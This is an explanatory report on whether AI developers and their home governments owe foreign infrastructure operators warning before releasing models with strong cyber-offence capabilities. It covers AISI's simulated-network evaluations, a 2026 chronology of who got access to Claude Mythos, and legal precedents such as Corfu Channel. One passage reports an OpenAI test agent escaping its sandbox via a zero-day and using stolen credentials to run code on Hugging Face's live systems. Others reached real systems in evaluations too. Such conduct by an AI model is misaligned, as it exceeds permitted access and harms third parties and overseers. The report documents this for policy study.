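# Whether AI developers and their governments must warn other countries' infrastructure operators before releasing models with dangerous cyber capabilities

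## What a cross-border warning is and who might owe it

Some AI models can now find weaknesses in computer software and use them to break into networks with little human help. The strongest come from a handful of companies. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, noted in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, and that Mistral of France is the only prominent one in the EU. The organisations at risk are in every country and include critical infrastructure operators, which run services a society cannot do without, such as power grids, banks, payment systems, hospitals and water works.

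A cross-border warning is notice of the risk from a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, sent by its developer or the developer's home government to operators abroad or to the authorities that help them. Whether anyone owes this notice before a developer releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, became a practical question in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, judged it too capable for public release and gave it only to selected organisations.

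### How a flaw becomes an attack

Suppose a hospital's server runs a program that receives files but never checks how long their names are. That oversight is a vulnerability. It does no harm by itself, but someone who notices it can write an exploit, in this case a file with a name so long that it spills over into the server's memory and makes the machine run the sender's commands. In the intrusion that follows, the attacker uses that machine to look for stored passwords, log in to other machines and work towards the patient records or the backups. The program's maker can publish a patch, a corrected version that checks the length, but it protects only the hospitals that install it.

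By custom, a well-meaning researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and holds off publishing, often for up to 90 days, while the maker prepares a patch. If an attacker finds the flaw first, it is a zero-day, meaning the maker does not know about it and no patch exists.

Even a patch can help attackers, who compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw it fixed. The ESRB warns that current models can turn a patch into a working exploit in well under a day, whereas defenders used to have weeks. Banks struggle to match that pace because their regulators require them to test a change before it goes live. Many organisations never catch up. *When machines attack* (2026), by Crisanto, Currat and Yong of the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency classed as critical in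 2025, down from 38% the year before.

The problem is international because operators in different countries mostly run the same software. The Linux kernel, for example, is the core of an operating system that runs servers worldwide. Its developers patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Until it was patched, each flaw was present in every machine running the affected version, whether at a bank in Nairobi or a water works in Lyon. A single fault can disrupt many countries even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike knocked out computers in many countries at once, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest US companies more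 than $5 billion.

### What the models can do

The longest public series of measurements comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. Its best-known test, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, or about eleven steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated power plant where the attacker has to get from the office computers to the controls of the cooling system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability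 advancing?* reports those results and estimates that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It follows many recommended defences and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke through it in every completed run.

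| Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached full control or the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

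The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the result is limited because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders is probably the most serious limit, since staff at a real bank would see alarms and could cut off an attacker. The safeguards do somewhat restrict what ordinary customers can get from the model. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

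Two other tests come closer to real software. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn 898 real flaws into working exploits. Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class.

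Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, and described that gap as the time defenders have to prepare. If the same lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a model with its abilities by the spring or early summer of 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the bigger jumps that began in April 2026.

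Crisanto and colleagues describe how one person used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies and take more than 150 gigabytes of data between December 2025 and February 2026. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, though none of the weaknesses they exploit is new, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). An operator that carried out ordinary security measures well would therefore have stopped much of what has happened so far.

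### Four things that "warning" can mean

A capability warning is notice that a model can do something dangerous, without naming particular flaws. The NCSC issued one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day of the Zero Energy result. It told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Operators can respond to such a warning by replacing old systems sooner, putting staff on call for patches and practising running the service by hand. Attackers learn almost nothing from it, so it can go to everyone.

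A warning loses value with delay. By Constantin's account, AISI had an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November and finished testing it three days later. OpenAI, which itself rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", launched it soon afterwards. The British warning came about two weeks after the launch.

A vulnerability warning identifies a specific flaw in a piece of software. If it comes with a patch, the response is mostly routine: operators find the machines running the affected version, install the patch, and check that it worked. Without a patch, they can still switch off the affected feature or watch for signs of an attack, but any attacker who obtains the warning also learns where to look. This is why, under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, people who find a flaw tell the software's maker first and the public later.

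Frontier models strain this practice because they find so many flaws. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that over 99% of the flaws it had found still had no patch. Nobody could expect such a list to stay secret once it went to operators in every country, and most operators could not work through it. In *A Mythos moment?* (2026), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count almost 20 newly published critical flaws a day after 1 April 2026, twice the rate of 2022 to 2025.

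Early access lets a defender use the model before general release to find and fix its own flaws. This covers code that no outsider will examine, such as a payment company's in-house programs. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, around 400 of them serious. But the recipient needs engineers who can run the model and enough staff to fix the flaws it finds, and a small water utility has neither. Early access also gives more people a dangerous tool, so developers limit it. Anthropic's programme for Mythos, Project Glasswing, expanded in June 2026 to organisations in more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world.

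The fourth kind is notice of an incident already under way, when a person or a model is inside the operator's systems. Such notice can be owed before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI gave an internal cyber test to an agent, a model that acts on its own with software tools, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Looking for the answers, the agent used a zero-day to get out of its test environment and onto the internet. It guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the solutions and used stolen credentials to run code on its live systems. Hugging Face was not a customer in this test and had not agreed to any of it. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

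An operator that hears of an intrusion can disconnect the affected machines, change its passwords and alert its customers, but it has to hear quickly. According to a CrowdStrike figure that Crisanto and colleagues cite, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other machines. A message that passes through two foreign ministries will arrive too late to prevent that, though it may still help with the clean-up.

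### Who would owe it, and to whom

The developer usually learns of the danger first. Its home government may learn next, from its own tests or from the developer. The warning can then pass to foreign governments, to each country's CERT, and finally to the operator. A CERT (computer emergency response team, also called a CSIRT) is a national or industry-wide team that receives security warnings and passes them on. The first was set up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet.

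Everyone between the developer and the operator is owed a warning and also has a duty to pass it on. A foreign government may have a claim to be told, and once told it must tell its own hospitals and banks. If developers only have to warn governments, an operator gets little protection when its government withholds the warning.

In practice, information often takes other routes. Developers can give operators early access directly. When a developer reports a flaw to the software's maker, the resulting patch becomes available to users everywhere, without anyone having to identify them. A foreign government can also test a model itself, as the UK did before OpenAI, an American company, released GPT-6.2 Astra. A country with no testing institute has to rely on what developers and other governments choose to tell it.

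Without an obligation to warn, those who know about a flaw have a weak incentive to report it. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that when many institutions share the same code, whoever finds a flaw bears the cost of finding and reporting it while most of the benefit goes to others, so firms are likely to do too little of both. That is a reason to want some kind of obligation, though it does not settle which kind.

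A legal duty comes from a treaty, customary international law, a statute or a contract, and breaking it has consequences such as a fine, damages or a claim by one state against another. Treaties and customary law mostly bind states. Companies must follow the statutes of the places where they do business, and the ESRB points out that the EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models from any country once they place a model on the EU market. A non-binding norm is an agreed expectation, and breaking it brings criticism but no penalty. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a set of these norms for how states should act in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share the remedies.

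A moral duty to warn can exist without any agreement. It can arise from having created a danger, from being the only one who knows of it, or from being able to prevent grave harm with little sacrifice. A developer may therefore be wrong to keep silent even when the law allows it.

There are four positions on cross-border warnings. Some people think home governments owe the warning, because they have authority over the developer and a responsibility to take reasonable steps to stop people using their territory to harm other states. Others place the duty on developers, who create the danger and know about it first. A third group would warn only trusted partners, because each additional recipient could leak the information to attackers. A fourth sees no need for a separate duty, because existing security rules and channels for reporting flaws would be enough if operators and authorities used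 them faster.

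## Who was warned about Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced on its website that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company did not plan to release the model generally. The announcement gave operators in every country the same warning about the model's capabilities at the same time. Countries differed in whether anyone had told them privately beforehand, whether their own government called operators in to explain the danger, and whether those operators could run the model on their own systems.

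### The first day

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, all American. Nine are large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network company Cisco, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two are the Linux Foundation and a single bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave early access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some of these may have been foreign, since The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* mentions a handful of European partners. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so Anthropic was able to warn the defenders it chose well before the public.

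Anthropic also wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence, but it mentioned no other government. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company had briefed senior US officials and key people in industry before the announcement, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) says the Bank of England was also briefed, but gives no date or source. If the Bank was briefed before 7 April, the news does not seem to have reached its governor, Andrew Bailey. In a speech on 15 April, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*, he talked of waking up to the news "last Friday", which would be 10 April.

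The US government warned its own banks on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting at the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Most of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the Treasury meeting on Fox News, and a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), dates it to 7 April. The guest list comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, and that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan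 was unable to.

Hassett added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". If he was right, Washington had early notice of the release and influence over its timing. Within ten days, the chief executives of JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and BNY said their banks were working with the model, as The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported.

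### Canada, Britain and Japan pass the warning on

Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April. A ministry spokesperson confirmed that they discussed the new model.

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview itself, so the government had evidence beyond Anthropic's own account. This was useful because a company that describes its product as dangerously powerful is also advertising it. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the episode "very much a PR play", as The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* noted, and pointed out that another firm had reproduced some of the findings with older, cheaper models. On 15 April, in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to every business leader in the country, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had assessed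 before. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get a government-backed security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free alerts.

The communications regulator Ofcom then wrote on 21 April to the operators of essential services it supervises. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, told them to assess the risk and act on it, in line with their existing security duties. She described the same AISI evaluation as showing a model "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones. An operator that received both letters within a week would have had reason to be unsure how large an increase in capability to plan for. Capability warnings contain no technical detail that a recipient could check, so small changes in wording as a warning is passed on change its message.

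Banks had a separate session on 22 April, when the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group met. The group brings together the heads of Britain's eight largest banks, some insurers and market infrastructure firms, the financial authorities and the NCSC. Its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, said afterwards that the industry was prepared (James, 2026). By 15 May the authorities had sharpened their tone, and a joint statement from the FCA and its fellow regulators told firms to consider automated defences that could work at the speed of AI-driven attacks (FCA, 2026).

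Japan's authorities held their first meeting on 24 April, with the central bank governor, the heads of the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), the finance minister said the threat was already upon them.

Except for AISI's results, these meetings and letters mostly relayed what Anthropic had published. None of them gave an operator the means to search its own code, such as access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that on 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe promised British financial institutions would have Mythos "in the next week". Four weeks later, Reuters still described access for British and European banks as something Anthropic aimed to provide.

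### Europe asks

In the week after the announcement, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Some European regulators and executives there told the Financial Times that they had too little information to judge the threat, since most could not test the model. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said that "we are now contemplating what is the right answer". European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde praised Anthropic as a responsible company but said she did not think any governance framework existed for such a case.

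The European Commission confirmed on 17 April that it was talking to Anthropic (Reuters, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). Its spokesman noted that the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which obliges it to assess and reduce risks from its services. The talks did not lead to access. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, then told a conference in Rome on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access", partly to avoid giving some firms a competitive advantage (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

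His colleague Michael Theurer, the chief bank supervisor, went further eight days later. In an interview with Canepa (2026), *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, he called for an official European request to the company, "or rather the United States". He thus assumed that Washington would decide. Theurer also said that German banks understood the danger perfectly well but could not test which of their own weaknesses the model would find. They had been warned about its capabilities but had no early access to it. ECB supervisors were then asking euro-area banks about their preparations, but without access to the model they could tell the banks little that was not already public.

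No European government had access to Claude Mythos when euro-area finance ministers discussed it on 4 May. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that the White House had spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations. The administration feared misuse and thought that the controls needed for a larger group were not yet in place. The US National Security Agency was already using the model. But the Swiss financial regulator warned that immediate, broad access could endanger banks, because findings might arrive faster than their security staff could handle them.

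The Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May, according to Sharecast News (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that around the same time Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, citing short notice. Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access. Over the following weekend Anthropic told them that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

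ENISA had been offered access, though, but did not yet have it. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, and then the US export directive of June intervened. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized", in the words of MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). On 10 September, 156 days after the announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor model.

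### Tokyo hears from the US Treasury

Japan got its access through Bessent. He dined with finance minister Satsuki Katayama on 11 May and met her formally the next morning. Right after the meeting, she said only that the US Treasury had made progress on "protocols" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that the American side would share what it knew, according to a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency. On 22 May she disclosed that Bessent had also told her of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. She repeated this publicly on 29 May and 2 June.

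It is less certain what Bessent told the banks themselves. Nikkei wrote that he had "likely" told the three megabanks of their access at a meeting on 12 May. Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person for the two-week figure. But Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the Americans promised only to "positively consider" access.

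Katayama acknowledged that the arrangement was unusual. She said on 2 June that the two governments had agreed to coordinate the timing of the announcement. In principle, she said, the banks were dealing with a private company, "even if the government is taking a leading role". She also referred to an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That suggests closer American allies came before Japan in at least one case.

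At a press conference on 29 May, a reporter asked Japan's finance minister how other infrastructure would benefit. She said the technology vendors serving the big banks would learn from the work and could pass the lessons on to their other large clients. She could promise nothing for sectors without such relationships of trust, because the contracts were private. When a reporter asked about Anthropic's plan to make a model comparable to Mythos generally available, she replied, "We have not received any such notification," according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. Seventeen days earlier, the Treasury Secretary of the United States, a close ally of Japan, had promised her access to the restricted model.

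### The Financial Stability Board

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, through which regulators from the G20 countries watch for risks to the global financial system. In mid-May the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that he had asked Anthropic to brief the board's members on the flaws Mythos was finding. The briefing would be for G20 finance ministries and central banks. Neither Anthropic nor the board had responded to requests for comment, and the date was not public, so there is evidence that a briefing was planned but not that it took place.

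On paper it was the widest official warning of the spring. It would reach Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which appear nowhere else in this chronology, as well as China and Russia. But it would go only to ministries and central banks, which would have to pass the substance on to operators in their own countries.

### Who was told, and when

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing, which had roughly 50 partners, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group covers power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says were not well represented in the initial group. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it could use the model, so some started later than the 2 June offer.

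In the table, "on record" means that a named person or body involved has confirmed the event.

| Date (2026) | Who warned | Who received | Form of warning | Days after 7 April | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before 7 April | Anthropic | US officials; selected partners | Talks; early access | Before | On record; details unnamed |
| 7 April | Anthropic | The public | Capability warning | 0 | On record |
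| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Heads of the largest US banks | Capability warning in person | 0 | On record; guest list unnamed |
| 10 April | Canadian finance ministry and central bank | Canadian banks | Meeting | 3 | On record |
| 15 April | UK ministers | All UK businesses | Open letter, with AISI's results | 8 | On record |
| 21 April | Ofcom | UK essential services it regulates | Letter | 14 | On record |
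| 22 April | UK financial authorities and NCSC | UK banks, insurers, market infrastructure | Meeting | 15 | On record |
| 24 April | Japanese authorities | Megabanks, stock exchange | Meeting | 17 | On record |
| 12 May | US Treasury Secretary | Japanese government | Promise of early access | 35 | On record |
| 12 May | US Treasury Secretary | Japanese megabanks | Promise or hint of early access | 35 | Unnamed; accounts differ |
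| Mid-May (report) | Anthropic, at Bailey's request | G20 finance ministries and central banks | Planned briefing | About 41 | Unnamed |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic | European Commission, for ENISA | Offer of early access | 53–54 | Unnamed; offer later on record |
| 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Offer of early access | 56 | On record |

Anthropic declined to name the new members. Crisanto and colleagues, drawing on the Financial Times, list fourteen of the added countries: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The list, which is incomplete, includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The recipients include Samsung, NATO and Swift, whose network carries payment messages between banks worldwide.

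Anthropic's criterion for choosing partners helps to explain the gap. The company looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The power grid of a country of ten million would rarely qualify by that measure, however badly an attack would hurt the people who live there. Such countries benefit indirectly from the patches, since many of the new partners are vendors with customers abroad, but those patches don't fix the ageing programs that a national utility wrote in-house.

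### Later releases

OpenAI was quicker to offer foreign governments access, but the public had the underlying model, GPT-5.5, before most operators abroad had a version for defence. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but it had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, as often as the first Mythos Preview. After releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave selected defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests. On 11 May a Commission spokesman said the company was "proactively offering" access. By late May some Japanese financial institutions, already OpenAI customers, also had GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government. In June OpenAI said it had expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*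 (2026).

According to Crisanto and colleagues, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners and told the US government about their participation. OpenAI also said that general release would follow in the coming weeks, which gave everyone some notice. It is unknown whether any of the partners was a foreign infrastructure operator.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the general public on 9 June. A week earlier it had written that releasing such capabilities safely would need safeguards that it had not yet developed and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. The launch partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before this release. The organisations that joined on 2 June had one week, minus the time their security checks took. ENISA began testing about three months after the release.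 The lead times were in effect a little longer, because the export directive took Fable 5 off the market three days after launch and for the rest of June.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about its cyber capabilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to the model within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That was much faster than 156 days, but it still came after release. Published accounts of these four releases do not name any foreign operator that was notified privately before the public.

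### Discretion and ties

Large banks in New York were testing Claude Mythos in April while comparable banks in Frankfurt and Tokyo were asking for it. Someone defending Anthropic could say that it ordered its partners by how much good each could do. That would justify starting with software makers, whose patches reach users everywhere, but it does not explain why some banks had access before others. Those banks differed in their relationships. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, the heads of the big American banks could be called to the Treasury, and Japan's finance minister raised the Japanese banks' case with Bessent in person. The EU waited longer than any of them, although Anthropic had signed its code of practice.

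No rule appears to have determined any of these decisions. Anthropic chose its partners, the White House reportedly slowed their expansion, and Bessent brought the good news to Tokyo. Since 2 August the AI Act has let the Commission demand access to a model, but the Commission has not said whether ENISA got its copy of Mythos 5 through that power or through months of political pressure.

A good relationship with a developer also does not guarantee a warning about its next model. AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos Preview, and Britain's early letters drew on its results. But the Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had it (relayed in The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). AISI's testing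 depends on partnerships with developers, so Britain had no right to insist on testing it. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

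## The view that home governments owe the warning

The governments left waiting for Claude Mythos could cite no agreed rule that entitled them to notice. Some argue that international law already contains such a rule. They reason that a state controls its territory and other states cannot see what happens there, so it must tell them when it learns of something there that threatens them. On this argument, the United States owes a warning about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, China about Chinese models and France about Mistral's, whatever the companies do.

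Nobody wrote this law with AI in mind. Its best-known precedent is a judgment about sea mines.

### The Corfu Channel judgment

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* hit another while towing her. Forty-five officers and sailors died, according to *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), a digest from IILJ, an institute at New York University. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 mines in the channel.

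The International Court of Justice (1949) never established who had laid the mines. Britain suspected that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's consent, but the judges found the proof insufficient. They still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the minefield and had told nobody. They wrote that Albania had been obliged to notify shipping in general about the minefield and to warn the British ships as they approached. They derived both obligations from "elementary considerations of humanity", from freedom of navigation at sea, and from every state's duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

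The judges considered timing separately for each obligation. If someone had laid the mines the night before, Albania might not have had time to issue a general notice. But a look-out post reported the British ships at about one in the afternoon, almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania could have signalled to the ships in that time and did nothing.

A warning about a model's capabilities resembles Albania's duty to notify shipping in general, and a message to an operator whose network an attacker has already entered resembles its duty to warn the approaching ships. Albania was responsible because it knew of the danger and gave no warning, though nobody proved that it had created the danger. It owed the notice to ships of every flag.

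The Corfu Channel judgment has two weaknesses as a precedent. Albania's own counsel conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time, so the parties argued over what Albania knew, and the judges never had to defend the duty to warn against a state that denied it. The ships were also damaged in Albanian waters, whereas a hospital in Lyon that lost its patient records in an attack using an American model would be harmed outside US territory.

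### Notice before the danger starts

Under the no-harm rule, a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in ways that do serious damage in another state. Arbitrators applied the rule in the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, after fumes from a private Canadian smelter had damaged land in the US state of Washington. The rule requires due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent harm, so a state that made those efforts has complied even if harm follows.

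In 2001 the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of jurists that drafts rules for states to adopt, worked the no-harm rule into a procedure. The text, as reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), gives a state several steps to take before it lets a hazardous activity go ahead:

1. It requires the operator to get its authorisation, and it assesses what harm the activity could do abroad.
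2. If it finds a risk of significant harm, it notifies the states likely to suffer it and sends them the technical information behind the assessment.
3. It waits for their reply, for up to six months, before it decides.
4. If any of them asks, it consults them on how to reduce the risk. They have no veto.

A state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds for worry can ask for one. If the other government refuses, it must give documented reasons. It may hold back secrets vital to its national security or to industry, but it must still share as much as it can. In an emergency, it must notify the other states without delay and by the fastest means it has.

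In April 2026, Germany's chief bank supervisor wanted Europe to make an official request to Washington over Mythos. These articles would have entitled Germany to ask for the risk assessment, though not for the model, and would have required Washington to explain a refusal in writing.

The six-month wait would be much harder to apply. If Washington had sent its notice on 2 June, when Anthropic widened Project Glasswing, the longest permitted wait would have ended in early December, after GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on the market. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, so a full wait could hold back an American model until anyone could download a similar one. To work for AI, the rule would need a wait of weeks.

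The articles are also not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them, as the Commission's former rapporteur on the subject records (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty that grew out of them. The articles bind states only where they restate customary law, the unwritten rules states follow because they believe the law requires it. The no-harm rule has that status for environmental damage, but the six-month wait almost certainly does not.

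### Two treaties with a clock

The binding duties to notify that states have accepted cover particular dangers. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state where it happened must tell the states at risk at once, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty covers privately run plants. Each state also names a contact point that is available day and night.

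The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. A government must give notice if at least two of four conditions hold: the outbreak's impact is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The 24 hours run from the government's own assessment, so a slow assessment delays the notice, and the regulations carry no penalty.

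| Rule | What triggers the notice | Who must hear | How fast | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel judgment | A state knows of a danger in its territory | Shipping in general; ships approaching the danger | In time to avoid it | On Britain and Albania; widely cited as custom |
| 2001 articles, before an activity | Assessment finds a risk of significant harm abroad | States likely to suffer it | Before authorisation, with up to six months for replies | No |
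| 2001 articles, emergency | An emergency in a hazardous activity | States likely to suffer from it | Without delay | No |
| 1986 nuclear convention | Accident that may send radiation across a border | States at risk and the Atomic Energy Agency | At once | On its parties |
| International Health Regulations | Event that may be an international health emergency | World Health Organization | 24 hours after assessment | On its parties |

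Both treaties apply only after something has happened. The 1986 convention doesn't require a government to notify its neighbours when a company designs a more dangerous reactor. The treaties are good models for the fourth kind of warning, notice of an intrusion under way, and an AI agent that breaks out of a test and into a foreign bank would closely resemble a radiation leak. Only the 2001 articles offer a ready procedure for warning before release, and they aren't binding.

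### The UN norms

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on norms that deal with computers directly. Besides the norm on reporting software flaws and sharing the remedies, three bear on foreign operators. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. They should answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and respond to requests to curb such attacks coming from their own territory.

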